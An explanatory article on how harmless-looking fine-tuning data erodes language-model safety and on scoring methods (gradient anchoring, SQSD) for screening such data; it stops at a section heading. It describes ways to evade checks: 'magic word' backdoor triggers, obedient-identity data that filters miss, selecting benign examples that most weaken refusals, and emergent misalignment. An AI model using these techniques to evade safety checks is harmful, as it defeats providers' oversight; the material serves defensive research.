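# Screening fine-tuning datasets by their measured effect on safety

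## How harmless-looking training data can weaken a model's safety

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that the model does a particular job better or writes in a particular style. Several AI companies sell this as a service, in which customers send in examples and the company trains and runs the resulting model. Before release, developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo part of that training. Sometimes the customer intends this, but it can also happen by accident, even when no single example in the customer's file looks harmful.

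Companies that offer fine-tuning have to decide which uploaded data to train on. They usually use a content filter, a classifier that judges a training example by what its text says. Researchers have since developed methods that give each example an effect score, an estimate of how much training on it would weaken the model's safety. These methods are meant to find safety-degrading examples, which make the model less safe whatever their text looks like.

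### From upload to served model

A hosted fine-tuning job starts with a file of sample conversations. Each one typically holds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message and the reply the customer wants from the model. A furniture shop might upload 300 customer emails with the answers its best clerk wrote. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The customer picks a base model, perhaps adjusts a few settings such as the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), and starts the job. The provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer an endpoint, an address where the customer's software can send requests. The provider keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training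 adjusts, so the customer's main means of changing the model is the data.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop taking new jobs from its remaining customers. Google Cloud still offers tuning, and its guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in the examples.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the two usual checks. Before training, a content filter scans the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if any material exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft runs automated, simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if it gives harmful answers too often. OpenAI runs a similar test across 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold.

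The test after training has the advantage of measuring behaviour directly. But it happens after the computing is done (Microsoft bears the cost, because it does not charge customers for a model that fails), and it shows the categories of failure without identifying the examples responsible. A customer can also evade it with a hidden trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals plus 100 harmful examples whose requests contained three "magic words". The model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of plain test requests, and to 63.3% of the same requests with the magic words added. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also warns about hidden triggers, and lists another common safeguard, moderating the finished model while people use it.

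### What one example does to the weights

During training the model assigns a probability to each possible next word of the reply. The loss is a number for how badly those probabilities match the reply in the file. For a single word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word: about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Fine-tuning searches for a weight change Δθ that makes the total loss small. For *m* examples, each with a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a target reply *a*, Qi and colleagues write the aim as

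$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where θ stands for the original weights. The formula has no term for safety. If a weight change that improves the furniture replies also happens to weaken refusals, nothing in the procedure holds it back.

The gradient of an example, as used here, is the direction and size of the weight change that training on it produces, before scaling by the learning rate. (Textbooks define it as the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way.) In a model with only two weights, if the gradient is +3 for one weight and −1 for the other, and the learning rate is 0.01, one training step changes them by +0.03 and −0.01.

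Many fine-tuning jobs leave the original weights fixed and use LoRA, which trains small added matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 LoRA adapter for that matrix adds two thin matrices with 262,144 weights in total, less than 2% as many.

An activation, or representation, is the vector of numbers that a model's layer computes as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, activations depend on the text. "How do I sharpen a knife?" and "How do I stab someone?" both begin with "How do I" but produce different vectors, and researchers can measure the distance between the vectors.

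Researchers usually measure a model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing. The ASR depends heavily on how replies are judged, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 explicitly harmful examples. They got an ASR of 95.3% when they counted every reply that lacked a refusal phrase, but 65.8% when they counted only replies that GPT-3.5 judged fully harmful.

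The common measure of a scoring method is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A method with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, flagging examples or datasets that would not have weakened safety in training. In a file of 100,000 examples with 100 bad ones, a threshold that flags just 1% of the good ones removes 999 harmless examples.

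### Ordinary datasets wear refusals down

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on four kinds of data. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and the researchers used versions without harmful content. The "identity-shift" examples train the model to present itself as an obedient agent. The table shows the share of 330 prohibited requests for which a GPT-4 judge gave the model's answer the highest harm rating, before and after fine-tuning. The rates before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

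| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 identity-shift examples (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The Alpaca and Dolly results were surprising. For Llama-2, the researchers used the officially recommended settings and made a single pass through the data. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

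Both models are now old, but later work finds the same effect in newer ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 checkpoints of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca and Dolly, and harmfulness rose in every case. They also had the Llama model answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage, which suggests that the loss of safety comes more from unfamiliar content or format in the replies than from the mechanics of training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses from LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though harmful data causes larger losses.

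In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4% when training could change every weight. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples brought it to 44.8%. The 75.4% calls for some caution because the training recipe was rough. It also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a customer would probably have noticed. Qwen2.5-7B held up much better under LoRA, where 5,000 examples raised its ASR from 7.3% to 9.1%.

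Training on recipes and trivia may weaken refusals because safety training is shallow, acting mainly on the first few words of a reply and on a sparse set of weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys this family of explanations. Guo and colleagues add evidence that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact and disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal. After training on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

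Scoring examples one by one makes sense if they differ enough in how much they weaken safety, but the evidence on this conflicts. He and colleagues picked 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples for their similarity to harmful ones. Training Llama-2 on them gave an ASR of 71.0%, against 13.0% for 100 random examples. This large gap is a good argument for screening. Guo and colleagues found that random examples alone did nearly all the damage (76.2%), and that the 100 examples whose gradients looked least harmful still produced 52.7%. However, their ranking measured only similarity to harmful answers. He and colleagues had already found that such a ranking also leaves damaging examples at the bottom of the list, so the 52.7% may partly reflect a poor ranking. That flaw doesn't affect the result for random examples, so if the training is harsh enough, removing the worst examples will probably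 not preserve the model's safety.

### Harm that a content filter can miss

Content filters can miss harmful examples simply because the filters are weak. When Qi and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their 100 openly harmful examples, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Their GPT-4 judge caught all 100, so a better classifier fixes this problem.

Identity-shift data are harder to detect. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations under a system prompt that renamed the model "AOA", for Absolutely Obedient Agent. In some, the model restates its new identity. In others, it promises obedience in a fixed opening, then carries out an innocent request, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither the moderation tools they tried nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. The harmful test requests came with the same system prompt, which was not enough to make the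 models comply before fine-tuning. A filter that looks for pledges of obedience would presumably catch these ten, but the customer would then write different ones.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad data can cause broad bad behaviour that has little to do with the subject of the data. This is called emergent misalignment. The original dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with code containing security flaws, and GPT-4o trained on it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists wrong medical advice and episodes of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading) as other known causes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers misaligned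 the model slightly more than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are also the ones a filter is most likely to miss. Microsoft's four categories for training data cover neither flawed code nor bad financial advice.

The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on prompts outside those subjects. Low rates are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it above 50 out of 100 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. By that rule, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, more than the 4.0% that earlier work reported for deliberately misaligned code. A few per cent of misaligned answers is therefore weak evidence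 that a customer's data were malicious, though the model has still got worse.

### The ideal measurement and its price

A direct way to find an example's effect on safety is to train the model with it and without it, and compare. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, state this leave-one-out ideal as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, the effect of an example *x* in a dataset *D* is

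$$\text{effect}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta_{D \setminus x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta_{D})\big]$$

Here θ with the subscript *D* is the model after training on the whole dataset, and *D* \ *x* is the dataset without *x*. Safety is the model's average score on a set of harmful requests, and 𝔼 is the average over random variation in training, such as the order of the examples. A positive result means the model would have been safer without *x*.

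Measuring the effect of each example in a 10,000-example file by leaving it out and retraining takes one run on the full file and 10,000 more with one example missing from each. If a run lasts an hour on one machine, checking a single file takes about 417 days of computing. One run for each version of the file would not be enough, because results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different seeds and saw harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, a gap much larger than the effect that almost any single example among 10,000 would have. Repeating every run five times would bring the total to about 50,000 runs.

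Even with unlimited computing, the definition works only if the harmful examples have not already saturated the model, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2 on 50 openly harmful examples produced a harmfulness rate of 80.3%, and using 100 produced a rate of 80.0%. Removing any one of those 100 would probably have no measurable effect, so the definition would classify each one as harmless.

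Practical methods therefore approximate the ideal in four main ways. Gradient methods compare the weight change that training on an example would cause with the changes that known harmful or safe answers would cause. Activation methods measure whether the model's internal vectors shift toward those it produces when it complies with harmful requests. Influence functions estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if one example counted more or less in training. Trial runs train a model, often a small one, on all or part of a dataset, measure the damage and then discard the model, although repeated runs can give different results.

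## Comparing each example's gradient with harmful and safe answers

Retraining a model thousands of times to find the worst training examples takes far too much compute, but predicting the effect of a single training step takes little. In 2024 He and colleagues used such predictions to score the examples in Alpaca and Dolly and look for those that weaken refusals most. They guessed that if training on a cake recipe makes a model more likely to write instructions for a burglary, the recipe is probably bad for safety, even though its content is harmless. Several later methods build on their score or use it as a baseline.

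### Predicting the effect of one step

Suppose a model with weights θ trains on an example *z* with learning rate η. Writing *g*(*z*) for the example's gradient, the new weights are θ′ = θ + η*g*(*z*). The question is what this step does to the loss ℓ on some other example *z′*, such as a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. For a small enough step, the loss on *z′* changes almost in a straight line, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good estimate:

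$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

The symbol ∇ℓ stands for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient as defined earlier, so ∇ℓ(*z′*) = −*g*(*z′*). Putting this and the weight change η*g*(*z*) into the expansion gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle g(z), g(z')\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. One training step on *z* lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients.

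In the two-weight model from before, the training example has the gradient (3, −1) and the learning rate is 0.01. If the harmful answer's gradient is (2, 1), the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, and the loss on that answer falls by about 0.05. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the model becomes about 5% more likely to write it. If the harmful answer's gradient is (−2, 1) instead, the inner product is −7, and the same step makes the answer about 7% less likely.

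The result goes back to *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, in which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to trace a model's predictions to its training data and find mislabelled examples. They checked the approximation on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Across many training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. That is reassuring, but the network had only 240,000 weights, while language models have billions.

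To estimate an example's influence on a whole training run, Pruthi et al. add up the inner products over every step that uses the example. He et al. use only the inner product for the first step, computed at the original weights. Their method simplifies the one in *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024), which selects training data to teach a model a particular skill.

The simplification leaves out a correction for Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the change to each weight separately, so its steps can point in a somewhat different direction from the current gradient. Xia and colleagues estimate those averages by first training the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the data. They then score every example at several points during this warm-up. Scoring at the original weights avoids the warm-up, but it estimates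 an example's effect only at the start of training, and under a simpler update rule than most training runs use.

### Turning gradients into a score

Raw inner products favour short answers. The loss on an answer is an average over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and the gradients of many tokens partly cancel when averaged, so long answers tend to have smaller gradients. When He and colleagues ranked examples by raw inner products, short ones ranked highest and the selection made little intuitive sense. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports the same bias in a related score.

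Normalising each gradient, which means dividing it by its length, fixes this. The gradient (3, −1) has length √10, or about 3.16, and becomes (0.95, −0.32). The inner product of two normalised gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. However, the normalised score no longer predicts how much the loss will change. An answer that the model would already have written almost word for word may hardly move the weights, but it scores as high as an example that pushes them much harder in the same direction.

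He et al. also compute each gradient from only the first ten tokens of the answer. A safety-trained model's first words usually show whether it will refuse, so those tokens carry much of the relevant information. In a small comparison, the 100 top-ranked examples produced an ASR of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five. These figures come without a spread, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

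With this shortcut, nothing after the tenth token of the answer can affect the score. Two answers to the same programming request get the same score if they are identical except for a security flaw on line 30 of one of them. In this form, the method therefore could not pick out much of the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients over the whole document instead.

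He and colleagues drew an anchor set of ten harmful examples at random from the illegal-activities category of Qi and colleagues' 100 openly harmful ones. They average the ten normalised gradients into a single vector, *g*<sub>harm</sub>. A second anchor set pairs the same ten requests with safe answers from an existing safety-trained model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of these answers are near-identical refusals, and others explain in varied ways why the model will not help. Their average is *g*<sub>safe</sub>. Averaging saves work because each candidate is compared with the two averages rather than with every anchor example. It also smooths out noise. When the researchers cut the harmful set to five examples, the ASR from the top-ranked data fell from 54.8% to 17.1%, which suggests that ten is not far above the minimum needed.

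### What the safe anchor cancels out

The score for a candidate example *z* is the difference between its similarity to the harmful answers and its similarity to the safe ones:

$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

He and colleagues call this bidirectional anchoring. It equals the inner product of *g*(*z*) with the vector *g*<sub>harm</sub> − *g*<sub>safe</sub>. Both anchor sets contain the same requests, so the subtraction removes whatever their gradients share. For instance, an example might raise the probability of any fluent English answer to a question about burglary, including a refusal. This should count against the example only if it makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal.

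Suppose a model has two weights, with *g*<sub>harm</sub> = (0.8, 0.6) and *g*<sub>safe</sub> = (0.8, −0.6). Training on either harmful or safe answers would increase the first weight, but the two would move the second weight in opposite directions. The difference between the anchors is (0, 1.2), so only the second entry of an example's gradient affects its score.

| Example's gradient | Similarity to harmful anchor | Similarity to safe anchor | Two-anchor score |
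|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | −1.00 | 0.72 |

With both anchors, the example with gradient (1, 0) scores 0, because it makes the refusal and the harmful answer more likely by the same amount. On the harmful anchor alone, it looks almost as dangerous as the example with (0.6, 0.8). The last example makes the harmful answer slightly less likely but reduces the likelihood of the refusal by much more, so it shifts the balance towards harm. A ranking by the harmful anchor alone would put it at the bottom, among the supposedly safest data.

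Similarities in real models are far smaller than these. He and colleagues found that the average cosine with the harmful gradients was about −0.04 for random examples and 0.05 for list-style answers, which turned out to be unusually damaging. Those correspond to angles of about 92 and 87 degrees, so even the worrying examples are nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction. Because the ranking depends on such small differences, it isn't surprising that the choice of anchors matters a good deal.

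### Training on the highest-scoring examples

To test the score, He and colleagues trained models on the examples it ranked as most dangerous. They first used keywords to remove openly malicious prompts and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then took the 100 highest-scoring examples from each dataset and fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights on them for five epochs, in batches of 20. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

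Each resulting model answered 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. A GPT-3.5 judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the ASR is the percentage rated 5, which means the model fully carried out the request. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 0%.

For comparison, the researchers also selected 100 examples by activations. They took the model's final internal vector at the last token of each example and picked the examples closest to the harmful ones, with no safe anchor. The table gives the average ASR ± the standard deviation over five runs.

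| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| 100 chosen by activations | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 31.8% ± 6.0 |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 44.8% ± 8.2 |

The gradient score does find examples that weaken safety. On Alpaca, its 100 examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%, and a content filter would be unlikely to flag any of them. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-anchor selection on the same model and also got far more harmful answers than with random data. The chosen examples also weakened safety in other models.

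The choice between gradients and activations is less clear. On Alpaca, activations did slightly better on average, but the two ranges overlap. On Dolly, gradients did better on average, but with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, so fine-tuning on the same 100 examples produced quite different models depending on the seed. He and colleagues prefer gradients because they were more consistent across datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the activation ranking was reversed, with an ASR of 18.3% for its top 100 examples and 47.3% for its bottom 100.

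These rates probably overstate the damage the same 100 examples would do on many hosted fine-tuning services. The researchers changed every weight in the model, whereas many services use LoRA, and Guo and colleagues found that 100 ordinary examples did much less damage with LoRA. The ranking might still be right under LoRA, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

### How much the safe anchor helps

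A screening score must separate safe examples from dangerous ones, because a company that keeps low-scoring data gains nothing if that data is also dangerous. He and colleagues therefore also trained models on the 100 lowest-scoring examples, with and without the safe anchor.

| Dataset and anchors | ASR from top 100 | ASR from bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful only | 46.6% ± 17.2 | 53.1% ± 10.5 |
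| Alpaca, harmful and safe | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 3.8% ± 1.3 |
| Dolly, harmful only | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 47.9% ± 16.1 |
| Dolly, harmful and safe | 53.3% ± 17.4 | 17.5% ± 12.0 |

Without the safe anchor, the ranking is useless on Alpaca and reversed on Dolly. The examples least similar to harmful answers were about four times as damaging as random Alpaca data. He et al. suspect confounding factors that similarity to harmful answers doesn't capture. The example with gradient (−0.8, 0.6) above shows one way this could happen, since training on data that makes harmful answers less likely can reduce the likelihood of refusals even more.

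Adding the safe anchor mostly fixes the ranking. On Alpaca, the 100 lowest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 3.8%, compared with 13.0% for random examples. On Dolly the fix is only partial, since the 100 lowest-scoring examples gave 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones. The spreads overlap, so the low-scoring Dolly examples may not be worse than random ones, but there is no sign that they are better.

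Guo and colleagues did not see the same reversal when they ranked Alpaca by the harmful anchor alone, even after giving Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training. For example, in a version trained on 256 additional safety examples, the ASR was 54.2% for the bottom 100 and 83.0% for random ones. A one-sided ranking can evidently work to some extent on one model and fail on another, which is a good reason to include the safe anchor.

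The kind of harm in the anchor set matters too. When He and colleagues replaced the illegal-activities examples with ten hate-speech examples, the top 100 gave an ASR of 40.2% and the bottom 100 gave 11.1%. The score still put the two groups in the right order but separated them less. The test requests cover many kinds of harm, so a company would probably want to try several anchor sets before trusting one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* later found that the two-anchor score ranked data poorly in most of its tests, though its implementation subtracts a separate term for each of the two styles of safe answer. With two identical safe anchors, that rule would give the example with gradient (1, 0) a score of −0.8 instead of 0.

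### Later training steps

Fine-tuning on 100 examples for five epochs in batches of 20 takes 25 steps, but the score measures an example's effect only at the first step. By the tenth step, the weights and every gradient have changed, so an example that was harmless at the start may have become harmful.

There is a hint of this in a smaller comparison by He and colleagues, who trained for one epoch on either the 100 top-ranked or the 100 bottom-ranked examples. With batches of 20 (five steps), the top 100 gave an ASR of 48.8% and the bottom 100 gave 7.3%. With batches of ten (ten steps), the ASRs were 55.8% and 23.5%. The researchers suggest that small batches do more harm because they are closer to the score's assumption of training on one example at a time. But if that were the only cause, the gap between top and bottom should have widened, and it narrowed. A simpler explanation is that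 more steps do more damage whatever the data. The figures are reported without a spread, so neither explanation is secure.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to expect safety to degrade after the first training step. They assume that safety depends on a small set of directions in the space of weights, along which even slight movement can do serious harm, and that the first step on harmless data is nearly perpendicular to those directions. A first-order score would then not detect the risk. But the loss on the customer's data is curved, so the direction of training changes as the weights move, and under their conditions it turns towards the safety-critical directions.

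Early in training, the distance moved along those directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it grows at exactly that rate, training twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

The proof assumes a starting model that already meets its safety objectives perfectly, which no real model does, though the researchers say weaker conditions would suffice. The first-step score still separated damaging from less damaging Alpaca examples over 25 steps. The theory's limitations are more worrying for a customer's file of 10,000 examples, where one epoch in batches of 20 takes 500 steps. He and colleagues suggest using gradients from more points in the training run, which would make the method more like the fuller calculation they simplified.

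### Selecting dangerous data and filtering it out

He and colleagues set out to understand why harmless data weaken safety and did not build a filter. In each experiment, they trained on only 100 selected examples. They did not test what a fine-tuning company would do, which is remove the high-scoring examples and train on the thousands that remain. They also did not set a threshold or count false alarms, and they trained on only the two ends of each ranking, which for Alpaca means 200 of roughly 52,000 examples. A score could sort those extremes well and still do little better than chance in the middle, where most customer data would fall. Reddy and colleagues later tested a related score as a working filter.

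The 2024 work comes closest to testing filtering in an experiment on GSM8K, which resembles a real customer's fine-tuning job because it has a measurable goal. Training on 100 random maths problems gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.0% ± 17.5, and the 100 highest-scoring problems gave 53.4% ± 4.0. The 100 lowest-scoring problems gave 19.4% ± 16.0, roughly half the average ASR for random selection, but the spread was very wide.

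The researchers also report that the low-scoring problems were about as useful as random ones for learning maths, but the model learned little from either. It solved 18.4% of the test problems before fine-tuning, 21.0% (standard deviation 1.4 points) after training on random problems and 19.2% (standard deviation 1.7 points) after training on the low-scoring ones. The experiment therefore can't show how much a filter would reduce a dataset's usefulness.

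## Scoring examples by how far they push the weights in a dangerous direction

He and colleagues compared each example with the gradients of ten harmful answers, which predict only the first step of training on harmful data. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a team at Northeastern University in Shenyang instead trained a copy of the model on harmful data to the end and based a score on its final weights. Their method, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), estimates whether training on an example would push the weights towards the harmful copy or towards a copy with extra safety training.

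### Two directions in weight space

If training moves a model's weights from θ₀ to θ̂, the direction of that training is *V* = θ̂ − θ₀. Suppose a model with two weights starts at (1, 2) and its harmful copy ends at (1.3, 1.6). The danger direction is then (0.3, −0.4). Dividing it by its length, 0.5, scales it to length 1 and gives (0.6, −0.8).

The researchers built two danger directions for each model, one from 3,000 unsafe examples in BeaverTails and the other from 3,000 in Aegis, both public datasets. They trained the model on each set with LoRA for ten epochs, then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones. For the safety direction, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

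To check that the directions had the effects their names suggest, the team moved each model's weights along them without further training. A separate grading model rated the answers to harmful requests, and the safety score is the average rating, where higher means safer. Moving along either danger direction lowered the score in all three models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Moving along the safety direction raised it in Qwen3 and Llama-3.1. Llama-2 already scored above 6, and the extra training failed to make it safer, so its safety direction is informative only close to the original weights.

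### A steady drift and a sudden collapse

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless data and tracked how far the weights had moved along each direction. At training step *t* the distance is

$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat V \rangle$$

where the hat means that *V* has length 1. If harmless training takes the two-weight model from (1, 2) to (1.2, 1.9), it has moved by (0.2, −0.1). Its distance along the danger direction is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

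Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly moved its weights steadily along both danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. At first, the distance along the danger directions grew from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the safety score dropped to below 1.

The weights moved in the dangerous direction in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. Training on more data moved the weights farther. For Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 raised the final distance from about 8 to 12 and lowered the final safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

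The researchers think a safety-trained model stays safe under moderate movement of its weights until they leave a limited safe region. If so, a model can pass a safety test while it is close to the edge of that region, and an example that does little harm early in training can do much more later. Springer and colleagues also predict slow damage followed by fast damage, but in their theory the movement itself speeds up early in training. On Qwen3-8B, the movement was fastest at the start.

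It is less clear that the drift is specifically towards harm. The danger directions and the harmless fine-tuning both came from supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, while the safety direction came from DPO, a different method. Some of the drift could therefore come from supervised training on any new answers, harmful or not. A direction built by supervised training on safe answers would help to separate the two explanations, but the team did not build one.

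Springer and colleagues tried a related measurement that needs no harmful data. They took 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and estimated which weight changes would most sharply change the probability of such answers. They then measured how far fine-tuning on each of seven datasets moved two small models along those directions. When training could change every weight, bad medical and financial advice produced about as much overlap with these directions as openly harmful data, and most ordinary datasets produced much less. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. This is a reason for caution about SQSD too, because its drift analysis used only LoRA runs.

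### Computing the score

SQSD assumes that examples which push harder towards danger contribute more to this drift. To score an example, it starts with the change that one training step would make. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to each weight matrix it adapts. Let ∇<sub>B</sub> and ∇<sub>A</sub> be the directions in which changes to the two matrices would raise the example's loss fastest. Training steps the opposite way, hence the minus sign below. With learning rate η, the combined matrix changes by approximately

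$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\,(B \nabla_A + \nabla_B A)$$

The formula leaves out a fixed scaling factor and a term in η², which is negligible when the learning rate is small.

A module here is one adapted matrix, such as one of those in a layer's attention or feed-forward part. For each module *m*, SQSD divides the change by its length, projects it on the danger direction and on the safety direction, and subtracts the second result from the first. It then adds up the differences:

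$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left( \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m} \right\rangle - \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle \right)$$

Here is the calculation for a model with two modules of two weights each.

| Module | Change | Change scaled to length 1 | Danger direction | Safety direction | Difference |
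|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 2 | (3, −4) | (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |

The example scores 1.6. Without the scaling it would score 0.01 + 7 = 7.01, almost all of it from the second module. Another example with changes ten times as large in the same directions would have an unscaled score of 70.1, but its SQSD score would still be 1.6.

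The Taylor approximation from the previous section gives a second way to interpret the score. Ignoring scaling, the projection on the danger direction estimates how much better the harmful copy predicts the example's answer than the starting model does. The other projection estimates the same for the safe copy. Answers that the harmful copy predicts better than the safe copy does therefore tend to score high. A harmless recipe could score high if its style resembles that of the harmful answers.

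This suggests a score that takes less compute, which would compare the two copies' losses on the answer without computing gradients. The paper's comparisons do not include it. The two scores might well disagree, because a full training run moves the weights much further than one step, and the approximation gets worse with distance.

### Choosing the starting weights

The gradient depends on the weights used to compute it. Near the original weights, safety changes little as the weights change, so the researchers looked for starting points where it changes quickly. For the safety projection, they tried points along the safety direction and measured the slope of the safety score at each. For Qwen3-8B, they chose a point 20% of the way to the safe copy.

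They took the weights for the danger projection from pilot runs, which were ordinary fine-tuning runs on harmless data. They saved the weights every 150 steps and calculated how much safety the model had lost per unit of movement in the dangerous direction. For Qwen3-8B, the steepest loss came at step 5,850 of a 6,250-step run on Dolly, when the model had already lost much of its safety. The drift slows late in a run, so the calculation divides by small distances there, and noise in the safety score could make some late steps look more sensitive than they are.

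The choice of starting weights matters a lot. When they came from a less sensitive point, training Qwen3-8B on its highest-scoring Dolly examples led to an attack success rate (ASR) of 38.4% instead of 71.3%, so the score had missed many of the worst examples.

A provider would need the harmful copy, the safe copy and a pilot run for each model it serves. It might not need a pilot run for every customer, since the researchers reused Dolly pilots to score Alpaca for two of the three models. It would be harder to know whether the starting weights are good. In three of their 12 experimental settings, the researchers report switching from the most sensitive point to a lower-ranked one because the first point's scores did not predict the damage consistently. A provider screening a new file would not have the results that prompted those switches.

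### Testing the whole ranking

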